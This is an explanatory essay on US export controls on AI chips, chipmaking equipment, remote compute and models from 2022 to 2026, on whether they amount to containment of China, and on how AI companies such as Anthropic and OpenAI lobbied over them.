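# US Limits on Chips and AI Models as Containment of China, and Their Effect on Rules for American Developers

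## What do the limits cover, and what does "containment" mean here?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Later rules covered chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and in June 2026 the government applied export law to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has defended the chip limits mainly on military grounds. Beijing called the October 2022 rule "sci-tech hegemony" and "technological bullying", according to the legal note *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). Other critics use an older word, containment. American politicians and companies have also invoked the race with China, both to resist rules for American AI developers and to impose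 new ones.

Most of the limits restrict compute, the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, through repeated multiplication and addition on thousands of chips at once. Running the finished model also takes chips for every question a user asks. China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a think-tank survey of the controls. That leaves compute as one of the few scarce inputs that a foreign government can restrict. Chips from US companies made up 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's alone made up 67 per cent.

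With more compute, a country's companies can train larger models, run more experiments, serve more users and let models reason for longer over each answer. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites these gains in arguing for tight limits. Total compute matters more than the speed of any one chip because developers wire chips together. The institute estimates that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best at the time, could build training supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more money.

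Engineering matters as well as compute. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, and made up for the slow links with better engineering.

### The four points of control

A government can restrict a rival's access at four points: chipmaking equipment, chips, remote access to chips, and models.

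Five companies dominate the market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Limits on their machines keep Chinese factories from making competitive chips some years on, though they don't reduce the compute China has today. The limits on chips depend on this for much of their effect, because a buyer who can make a good substitute loses little from a ban. The equipment limits depend on allies, because Dutch and Japanese firms could in principle build machines without American technology and sell them freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended the equipment controls more than once since 2022, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

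Chips are physical goods, so exporters can count them and laboratories can test them. Buyers can also resell them, and smugglers route them through third countries and intermediary companies, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes.

Remote access lets a Chinese company use chips it does not own, by renting capacity in a data centre in, say, Singapore and training its model there. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes that advice and explains how the rule of November 2026 departs from it.

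Models can reach a foreign user in two ways. One is a transfer of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take them back. The other is use through an interface, where the customer sends text to the developer's servers and receives text in return, while the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access at any time. BIS wrote a control on weights in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule containing it, and deleted it in November 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts a June 2026 directive to the American developer Anthropic that went further, covering any provision of the company's two most advanced models to foreigners.

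### How an export control works

An export control usually requires the seller to get a licence rather than banning the sale outright, so how much trade continues depends on the policy officials use to judge applications. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number (3A090 for advanced AI chips), and specifies which destinations require a licence for each item. Separate rules add requirements for particular users and uses.

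Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant can persuade them to approve it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied this policy to advanced chips for China, but presumed approval for most of the other countries it covered. A company with its headquarters or parent in China also faced the presumption of denial, wherever its data centre was.

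Under case-by-case review, officials judge each licence application without presuming they will deny it. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). One condition caps a product's shipments to China at half the quantity the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters still need a licence, which officials can refuse.

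American rules also reach goods that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under US law if its makers used certain American software or technology, or equipment derived from them. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, every high-end chip in the world at the end of 2022 was made using such software, technology or equipment. This is why a single government could attempt a near-total cut-off.

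The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. BIS added the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, over evasion of sanctions on Iran, and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, over support for China's military modernisation. BIS can also tell a single company that specified exports now need a licence, without issuing a general rule, by sending what lawyers call an is-informed letter. Nvidia and its competitor AMD received notice of restrictions on their best chips at the end of August 2022, more than a month before the first public rule.

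US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A chip designer may therefore need a licence to show certain files to a foreign colleague in the same office. The June 2026 directive applied a similar idea to AI models by covering foreign nationals living in the US.

### How the rules measure a chip

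BIS decides which chips to control with a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest score counts.

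Data sheets need care, because the rule uses speeds for dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing. Nvidia lists the H100, in its fastest version, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In a footnote to an H100 data sheet, Nvidia (2024) says that such figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, and that speeds are half as high without it. The dense speed is therefore about 989.5 trillion:

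H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

For the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives 148 trillion:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that and the H20 less than half, but a lower threshold shaped the H20. The rule also controls data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 1.6 or more. From a TPP of 1,600 upwards, it controls them at a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, so it would have needed a licence if its TPP had been 32 points higher.

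Nvidia had modified chips to stay within the limits before. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the data rate and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800, until BIS dropped the data-rate test a year later.

TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but moves data to and from its memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. The Institute for Progress explains that processing speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits the running of a finished model. A chip with a low TPP can therefore still be good at answering users' questions. The January 2026 rule accordingly set two ceilings for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

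The US now measures rented computing in TPP too. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### Containment and four possible aims

Containment entered American policy in the late 1940s, when the diplomat George Kennan argued for a patient, long-term effort to check the expansion of Soviet power. He was thinking more of political influence than of industry. The United States and its allies applied the policy to technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), where they agreed from 1949 to 1994 on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's lists included civilian products with military uses, such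 as computers, and its members relaxed the limits on older computers as Western machines improved.

The American Action Forum argues that CoCom's controls slowed the targeted countries' technological progress but did not prevent them from acquiring what they wanted. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an earlier case, Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from rivals in America and continental Europe. CoCom was a joint system, but today's American controls have generally been stricter than those of US allies in Europe and Asia, and foreign suppliers can sell what American companies cannot.

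In the dispute over AI, containment means holding back Chinese AI as a whole, not just its military uses. Whether the American limits amount to containment depends on their purpose. They could have four aims, each of which would call for a different rule.

A ban on selling advanced chips to all of China is weak evidence that the US aims to do more than deny China military use. Narrower rules could bar only the army, its suppliers and the weapons laboratories, demand evidence of end use, and let an online shop buy freely. But the shop and the army want the same chip, and BIS argued in 2023 that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. An official who accepts this, and who doubts that anyone can police a data centre in China, will refuse the chip to the whole country. Exemptions are better evidence of the aim. The November 2026 rule, for instance, excludes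 computing that serves only a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that picks the next video or product to show a customer. That exclusion makes sense if the worry is military, and much less if the worry is Chinese AI in general.

To keep the gap fixed, BIS would raise the threshold every year or two, so that China could always buy what American companies had used a couple of generations earlier. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described past policy in roughly those terms in September 2022, before calling for "as large of a lead as possible".

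A government seeking the largest possible lead would keep the threshold fixed, or lower it, as American chips improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the gap grows more than fourfold if the threshold stays fixed for three years. Under the controls as they stood in 2025, Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one it could export to restricted countries; permission to sell the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. A government seeking the largest lead would also close other routes, including remote access and models, as they came into use, and would monitor total quantities as closely as the quality of each chip.

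A government that wanted to slow Chinese AI as a whole would adopt many of the same rules as one that wanted the largest lead. The two aims call for different decisions when a limit would hurt American companies. If the revenue from a chip sale would speed up American companies more than the chips would speed up Chinese ones, a government that wants the largest lead should approve the sale, and one that wants Chinese AI slower should refuse it. If the aim is to slow Chinese AI, we should also expect limits on plainly civilian services, and a willingness to keep them when American firms lose their market as a result.

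Slowing Chinese AI as a whole is containment in the full sense, and seeking the largest possible lead over China comes close. A country can lengthen its lead by moving faster itself, as Congress tried to do in 2022 with $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, but export controls lengthen it only by holding China back. Some advocates say this openly, including the American Action Forum, which advises policymakers to regard the controls as a tool for slowing China's technological progress, though not for stopping it.

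### Main measures, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment.
- **25 October 2023:** BIS publishes tighter chip thresholds and a longer list of controlled chipmaking machines.
- **5 December 2024:** BIS publishes further controls on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips use.
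- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a control on model weights.
- **16 January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds customer checks for contract chipmakers.
- **April 2025:** BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
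- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration says it will approve H20 sales after all.
- **8 December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
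- **15 January 2026:** BIS replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department requires licences before any foreign person may use Anthropic's two most advanced models.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS's remote-access rule takes effect and rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.

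## How did US officials justify the first chip controls?

The Biden administration announced its change of aim three weeks before it published the first rule. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Most of the speech dealt with public investment, foreign talent and alliances, and only a few sentences dealt with export controls.

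According to the White House text, Sullivan said the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. He rejected that approach for advanced logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data, and said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them. He based this on the "foundational" nature of such chips rather than their use in any particular weapon.

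Elsewhere in the speech he called American leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative. On that view, a shrinking lead is a security problem whatever the rival does with its chips. So when officials later defend the controls as "national security", they may mean keeping chips out of weapons programmes or keeping America ahead.

Sullivan also drew a lesson from the export controls that the US and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that such controls could not only block transfers of technology but also harm adversaries and weaken their forces over time.

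Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, repeated the new aim in the Brookings Institution's online conversation *Global China* (2022). He said the US could no longer just stay a couple of generations ahead and had to try to extend its "absolute advantage". Asked how officials chose which technologies to restrict, Chhabra said they looked for ones that are hard to build and slow to copy. He said it made no sense to restrict something that China could replicate overnight, or to give up a sale that a firm in another country would then make. These criteria concern whether a restriction would work, regardless of what the buyer would do with the technology.

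### The rule of 7 October 2022

The October rule covered a short list of products and every buyer in China. Sellers needed a licence for chips that reached the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) thresholds for both processing power and data rate, and for computers containing those chips. They also needed one for a wider range of goods if they knew the goods would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

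The rule also required licences for certain advanced chipmaking machines, and for any item under US export law that a seller knew would help a factory in China make advanced chips. American citizens and residents needed a licence to support such factories, even when supplying or servicing foreign equipment. BIS also extended its controls on foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres, universities and companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial-recognition software.

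The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the rule into force in stages. According to its summary, the equipment limits applied at once and the limits on Americans' work applied five days later. BIS gave no advance notice for public comment, and argued a year later that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts.

BIS gave three main reasons in the text of the rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It said China was also using supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. And it said China was using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for human rights.

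The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) qualified most of its statements of purpose. It intended to limit China's ability to obtain chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers, "for uses that are contrary to" American security and foreign policy interests. In the part on chipmaking, however, BIS wrote that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to those interests. It did not limit this claim to factories that supply the army.

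The evidence in the text is strongest for supercomputers. BIS said that the National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in two machines, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which officials believed were used in nuclear explosive work. BIS had put the university on the Entity List for that reason in 2015. For AI, BIS described kinds of military use but did not name a system.

Officials would presume denial for most licence applications. They would review applications case by case if the items were for chipmaking at factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. A South Korean company's factory therefore had a chance of getting a licence, while a Chinese hospital that wanted a restricted chip faced the presumption of denial, even for a harmless use. Officials based this distinction on ownership rather than use, and may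 have done so because they trusted foreign owners more or wanted to protect allies' investments.

### How officials explained the rule afterwards

Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, took questions at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on 27 October. In the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he denies that the rule was meant to destroy China's economy and calls the government's actions "purely about national security". He also says that BIS did not balance security against trade.

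Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace then asked Estevez whether officials had weighed the rule's effect on China's economy. Bateman said that even if the goal was to hold back the Chinese military, a large economic effect was foreseeable and might exceed the effect on the military. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration, but that national security would override it. He also argued that the damage was limited, because the rule covered the highest-end chips, the kind needed for the best sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, and China could still make chips for car airbags.

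Estevez's later answers were closer to Sullivan's September speech. Asked whether the controls would push China to build its own industry, he said that the US was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". The limits on components for chipmaking machines were partly meant to slow China's efforts. Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the chip threshold would rise as technology improved. Estevez said he expected it to stay the same, which would let the gap widen as American chips improved.

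Estevez was less consistent about what China could do to end the controls. He first said that his review of China policy would finish when the Chinese changed their behaviour. When a reporter asked what change would be enough, he listed threats to neighbours, human rights abuses and theft of intellectual property, but said that changing China's behaviour was not his job. Later he described export controls as helping to shape behaviour. China would need to know the terms if the controls were a bargaining tool, and Estevez offered none, which fits better with a lasting effort to stay ahead of China.

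By the following spring, the public explanation had become narrower. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), a speech at Brookings on 27 April, Sullivan said the US was protecting its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. He called the chip limits carefully tailored and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". He said they would stay focused on technology that could "tilt the military balance".

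In September, Sullivan had defended the widest possible lead because so much else depends on chips. He did not repeat that goal in his April speech, where he defended a narrow restriction because some chips matter to the military. The two views are compatible, but they imply different limits, since many foundational technologies are unlikely to alter a war.

Sullivan also cited the previous year's record trade with China as proof that the US was not cutting off trade. The record is good evidence against a general economic blockade, but it reveals little about AI, because soya bean exports and furniture imports can grow while sales of one kind of chip stop.

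In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to a public comment that quoted the "sliding scale" passage from Sullivan's September 2022 speech and called it a significant shift in policy. BIS said that Sullivan's remarks were an example of the administration previewing its policy and related controls, and that the 2022 rule was consistent with them. It tied that policy to fast-moving technology with sensitive military uses and to human rights violations. The agency that wrote the rule thus accepted its link to the goal of the largest possible lead, and gave military reasons for that goal.

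### Why BIS tightened the rule in October 2023

After a year, officials had found several gaps in the 2022 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips the limits didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. It therefore dropped the data-rate test that had kept Nvidia's A800 and H800 outside the controls.

The 2023 rule also added a test of performance density, a chip's score divided by its area, to stop buyers from using many smaller chips to match the performance of a restricted one. Suppose a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 8,000 into four 200-square-millimetre chips that score 2,000 each. Each smaller chip is below the main threshold of 4,800, but its density is still 10. The rule puts a data-centre chip in the most restricted group if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92, so these four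 would still qualify if designed for data centres.

BIS also found a geographic gap in the controls. It cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China, so it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and considered a buyer's location and its parent company. It asked for comments on how to deal with rented computing but did not yet regulate it. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by applying worldwide.

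In 2022 BIS presented AI as one of several uses of advanced computing, but in 2023 it centred its military argument on what it called frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models. It said such models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up military planning. It also listed target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons, uncrewed combat systems and cyberattacks. The same model can draft advertisements for a retailer and summarise intelligence reports, so an argument about the model also applies to the commercial laboratory that trains it.

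BIS allowed some civilian trade. It exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres. Sellers could export more powerful consumer chips to China if they notified BIS first and officials did not object within 25 days. They could export some weaker data-centre chips the same way, though not to military users. These exceptions support Sullivan's claim of a small yard, but they did not help civilian companies that wanted to train large models, because the chips best suited to that work stayed under the presumption of denial.

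### Could the US have restricted only the Chinese military?

The controls left out most chips, including those for cars, household appliances and ordinary electronics, but they put the top chips off limits to everyone in China, including an American company with a data centre there. Officials defended applying the limits so broadly by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy of removing the barriers between civilian and military technology. BIS wrote in both rules that, because of this strategy, exporters could no longer tell with confidence which sales were purely civilian.

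The best evidence for this comes from an earlier, narrower restriction. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen's October 2022 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts how the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres in 2015. Direct sales ended, but shell companies bought the chips for the National University of Defense Technology, which used them to build new leading supercomputers. American officials had little chance of catching such resales in China. Estevez said that BIS had one export control officer in Beijing, with help from other agencies, and that China had not cooperated with checks on end users.

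The Xeon case shows that buyers can get around a list of forbidden customers. They can also get around a ban on the whole country, as BIS found when Chinese companies turned to foreign subsidiaries, but such a ban removes the large legal stock from which a front company could buy. Bateman suspects that the civilian effect could be greater than the intended military one, and the number of chips each use requires gives this some support. Some weapons work might need only hundreds of chips, while a company that trains a frontier model needs many thousands. If a limited number get through, the state can steer them to the weapons laboratory and leave the company without any.

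Another version of the argument applies even if no one resells chips. According to CSIS, military-civil fusion aims to make the best Chinese commercial AI available to the armed forces at all times. If that works, even perfect inspection of data centres would not help, because an online retailer could use its chips exactly as promised and the army could still adopt the model it trained.

This is a better reason for a country-wide limit, but it weakens the claim that the limit is narrow. If any strong Chinese model is a military asset, then holding back the Chinese military means holding back Chinese AI, which is the containment that Beijing complained of. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since it would apply equally to weaker chips, to software and to training for Chinese engineers, and to any country whose armed forces buy from commercial developers.

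Officials offered little evidence of how much of this is true in practice. BIS wrote in 2022 that the Chinese government was spending heavily to eliminate the barriers between the civilian and military sectors, which implies that some barriers remained. In 2023 it cited China's openness about the strategy and its use of advanced technology against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The repression in Xinjiang supports the human rights reason for the controls, but neither it nor China's openness shows how often a commercial company's AI ends up in a weapon or a command centre.

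The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made two concessions in its replies to comments. One commenter argued that China's military systems mostly use older chips, which the controls barely affect. BIS accepted that certain weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design weapons do. The legal basis for the limits on Americans' work is a link to weapons of mass destruction, and BIS acknowledged that some of the covered activity may have no such link. Applicants could make that case when applying for a licence.

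China's policy of military-civil fusion is a valid reason to distrust promises about how chips will be used, and it makes a ban on the best chips defensible as a precaution. It does not explain why US officials wanted the largest possible lead, or why BIS based its threshold on a chip's usefulness for training AI rather than on the needs of any particular weapon.

### Three outside readings

Allen supported the controls and called them an astutely targeted step forward for American security. Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, helped pay for his analysis. Yet Allen described the policy more harshly than many of its opponents did, writing that the US had begun "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of the Chinese technology industry.

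He reached that conclusion by considering the parts of the rule together. When Nvidia disclosed in September that it could no longer sell its best chips to China, critics objected that the ban would help Chinese chip designers. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, and its customers would now have to buy from local rivals. Allen agreed that this would be a problem if the ban covered only chips. But the October rule also kept Chinese designers of high-end AI chips from using foreign factories and made American design software harder to exploit. It stopped Chinese factories from buying the machines to make such chips themselves, and withheld American components that China might have used to build its own machines.

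A government that cared only about weapons would also have to stop China from making substitutes, so this structure does not prove an intent to contain. The treatment of existing factories is stronger evidence. CSIS notes that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had begun mass production at the 14-nanometre level in 2022, eight years after Intel. The rule cut off even older equipment for that production line, and Allen concluded that the US was trying to push China's technology below its current level. The memory-chip maker YMTC faced similar limits while Apple was considering its chips for iPhones sold in China. BIS argued that advanced memory has missile and intelligence uses, but a phone supplier is far from the core of a "small yard" of restricted technologies.

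Allen also noted limits to the campaign. He wrote that the US was not trying to cause a recession in China, as it had tried to do in Russia, and that the chip thresholds affected a fairly small part of the market in 2022.

*The Illusion of Controls*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, agrees with Allen that the policy is broad but doubts that it can succeed. It explains that the older approach was to deny technology that had a likely military use, or whose transfer would weaken an American advantage in commercial technology with possible military applications. According to the essay, Sullivan instead sought the largest lead in whole fields, which in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chip production and supercomputing. That line was already blurred, because the older test covered some commercial goods, but Sullivan removed the need to show why a particular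 transfer mattered. The essay also warns that countries cannot easily use their place in a supply chain as a weapon, whereas Allen's case depends on America's ability to do so.

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said on 8 October 2022 that the US was abusing export controls to maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies so that it could keep its hegemony in science and technology. Part of this accusation is close to what American officials said themselves. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and a rule that stops Chinese companies from buying or making the best chips suppresses them in the ordinary sense of the word.

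The accusation of malice has less support. BIS denied that the controls were protective trade measures, and the immediate effects of the chip limits support that denial. Nvidia and other American sellers lost customers, whereas protective measures usually help domestic companies. Protectionism is harder to rule out as a motive for the equipment limits, because they also keep future Chinese competitors out of the market for advanced chips. Even there, the record shows that officials feared China as a military rival and had come to regard its commercial progress in computing as part of the threat.

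## Which companies and research groups argued for the limits, and which against?

In 2025 and 2026, companies with money at stake made many of the public arguments for and against the limits. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop frontier models and compete with Chinese developers, asked the US government for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which lost its Chinese market, asked for looser ones. Think tanks and academics argued on both sides, and some had ties to the companies.

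### Anthropic's case for a larger lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding China up, because its engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips.

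Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published the same month. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers get better models by using more compute in training. When training becomes cheaper, they train smarter models for the same money rather than buying fewer chips.
2. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
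3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China's own chips won't be competitive any time soon, so it will have them only if it can buy or smuggle American ones.
4. If China gets them, it could put more talent and capital into military uses than the US does, and might take the lead in far more than AI.
5. If it doesn't, only the US and its allies will have such AI for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.
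6. Well-enforced export controls therefore decide which of these two worlds comes about.

Amodei did not think DeepSeek had undermined this reasoning. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He thought V3, the DeepSeek model underlying R1, was weaker than year-old American models by a margin worth about a factor of two in compute. Together, these factors implied that V3 should have cost about eight times less to train than those models (4 × 2), and he judged its reported cost of $6 million to be no better than that. He added that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, many of which it could have bought legally. He argued that a smuggler might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hardly $100 billion worth.

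Like BIS, Amodei gave a military reason for the limits. He wrote in a footnote that he wanted to stop authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that China should still enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But the limits he proposed would cover the whole country, and so would hold back Chinese AI as a whole. He also wanted to extend them to Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company could still sell there at the time. He did not explain how the benefits would reach Chinese users, and Anthropic does not allow access to its own models from China.

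A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost at once. The commenter also offered the best reply, that these countries might lack the chips to run a stolen model at a competitive scale. If so, chips for running models matter as much as chips for training them, which strengthens the case against selling the H20.

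By the end of 2025, Anthropic's chief advocate in Washington was Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, who had defended the first controls while at the National Security Council. He led the development of US export control policy there between 2021 and 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Other Biden administration officials also joined Anthropic, including Christopher Fonzone, former general counsel to the director of national intelligence, who became a member of its national security advisory council.

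On 2 December 2025, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that the US and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan had used three years earlier. He said China already had more spare electricity, more science graduates and a manufacturing base more than twice the size of America's, and lagged meaningfully only in compute. He had run this policy in the Biden administration, which he criticized for acting too slowly.

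Chhabra asked the government to block sales of the H200 or anything close to it. Six days later, President Trump announced that he would allow such sales. Chhabra also asked the government to work with allies to tighten the limits on chipmaking machines, including parts and servicing, to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips and frontier models, and to draw up voluntary international standards for trustworthy AI.

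Anthropic had already acted on the third of these. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra said Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit, and that he knew of no other frontier developer with such a policy. He asked Congress and the administration to consider a similar restriction for the whole sector. This would also stop competitors from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away.

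### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic set out its position most fully in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. Amodei had worried about what China might do with millions of chips. Chinese developers had stayed within several months of American ones without that many, which Anthropic attributed to two workarounds: getting American chips by smuggling or through data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic argued that the US and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed off both.

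In its first scenario for 2028, Washington has closed the gaps in the controls. China will not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and the democracies use the time to set rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences. In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has put them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese models and data centres are spreading through poorer countries.

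Anthropic asked for three things:

- tighter controls, and more money to enforce them, against chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and the sale of chipmaking equipment;
- action against distillation, including a law making clear that it is illegal to harvest a model's outputs in this way, and more sharing of information among American developers;
- government help in exporting American AI hardware and models.

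Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could free them from that need. This is a serious reason to care who has such systems. But even in the first scenario China gets them a year or two later, so the limits would delay its access rather than prevent it. Anthropic argues that democracies could use the time to set norms, gain leverage over Beijing and make AI development safer.

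Anthropic would gain commercially from the first scenario, in which a few companies, all American, lead the field and Chinese firms compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". In the second, cheap Chinese models take a growing share of the world market. Anthropic would also lose little if Nvidia sold fewer chips abroad. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that Anthropic and Google mostly use chips from other designers, such as Google and Amazon.

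### OpenAI and the think tanks

OpenAI asked for similar limits and was more open about the sales it hoped for. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, with China and its closest partners in the bottom tier and barred from "democratic AI systems". He suggested extending the chip controls to parts used to make AI chips and to more of the chips used to run models. He also wanted the US to coordinate bans on Huawei's chips in friendly countries.

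Lehane wanted looser rules than Biden's for most other countries, with no caps on how much compute each could buy. He described the whole world except China and its few allies as the "total addressable market", and argued that Washington should help as much of it as possible to build on American AI.

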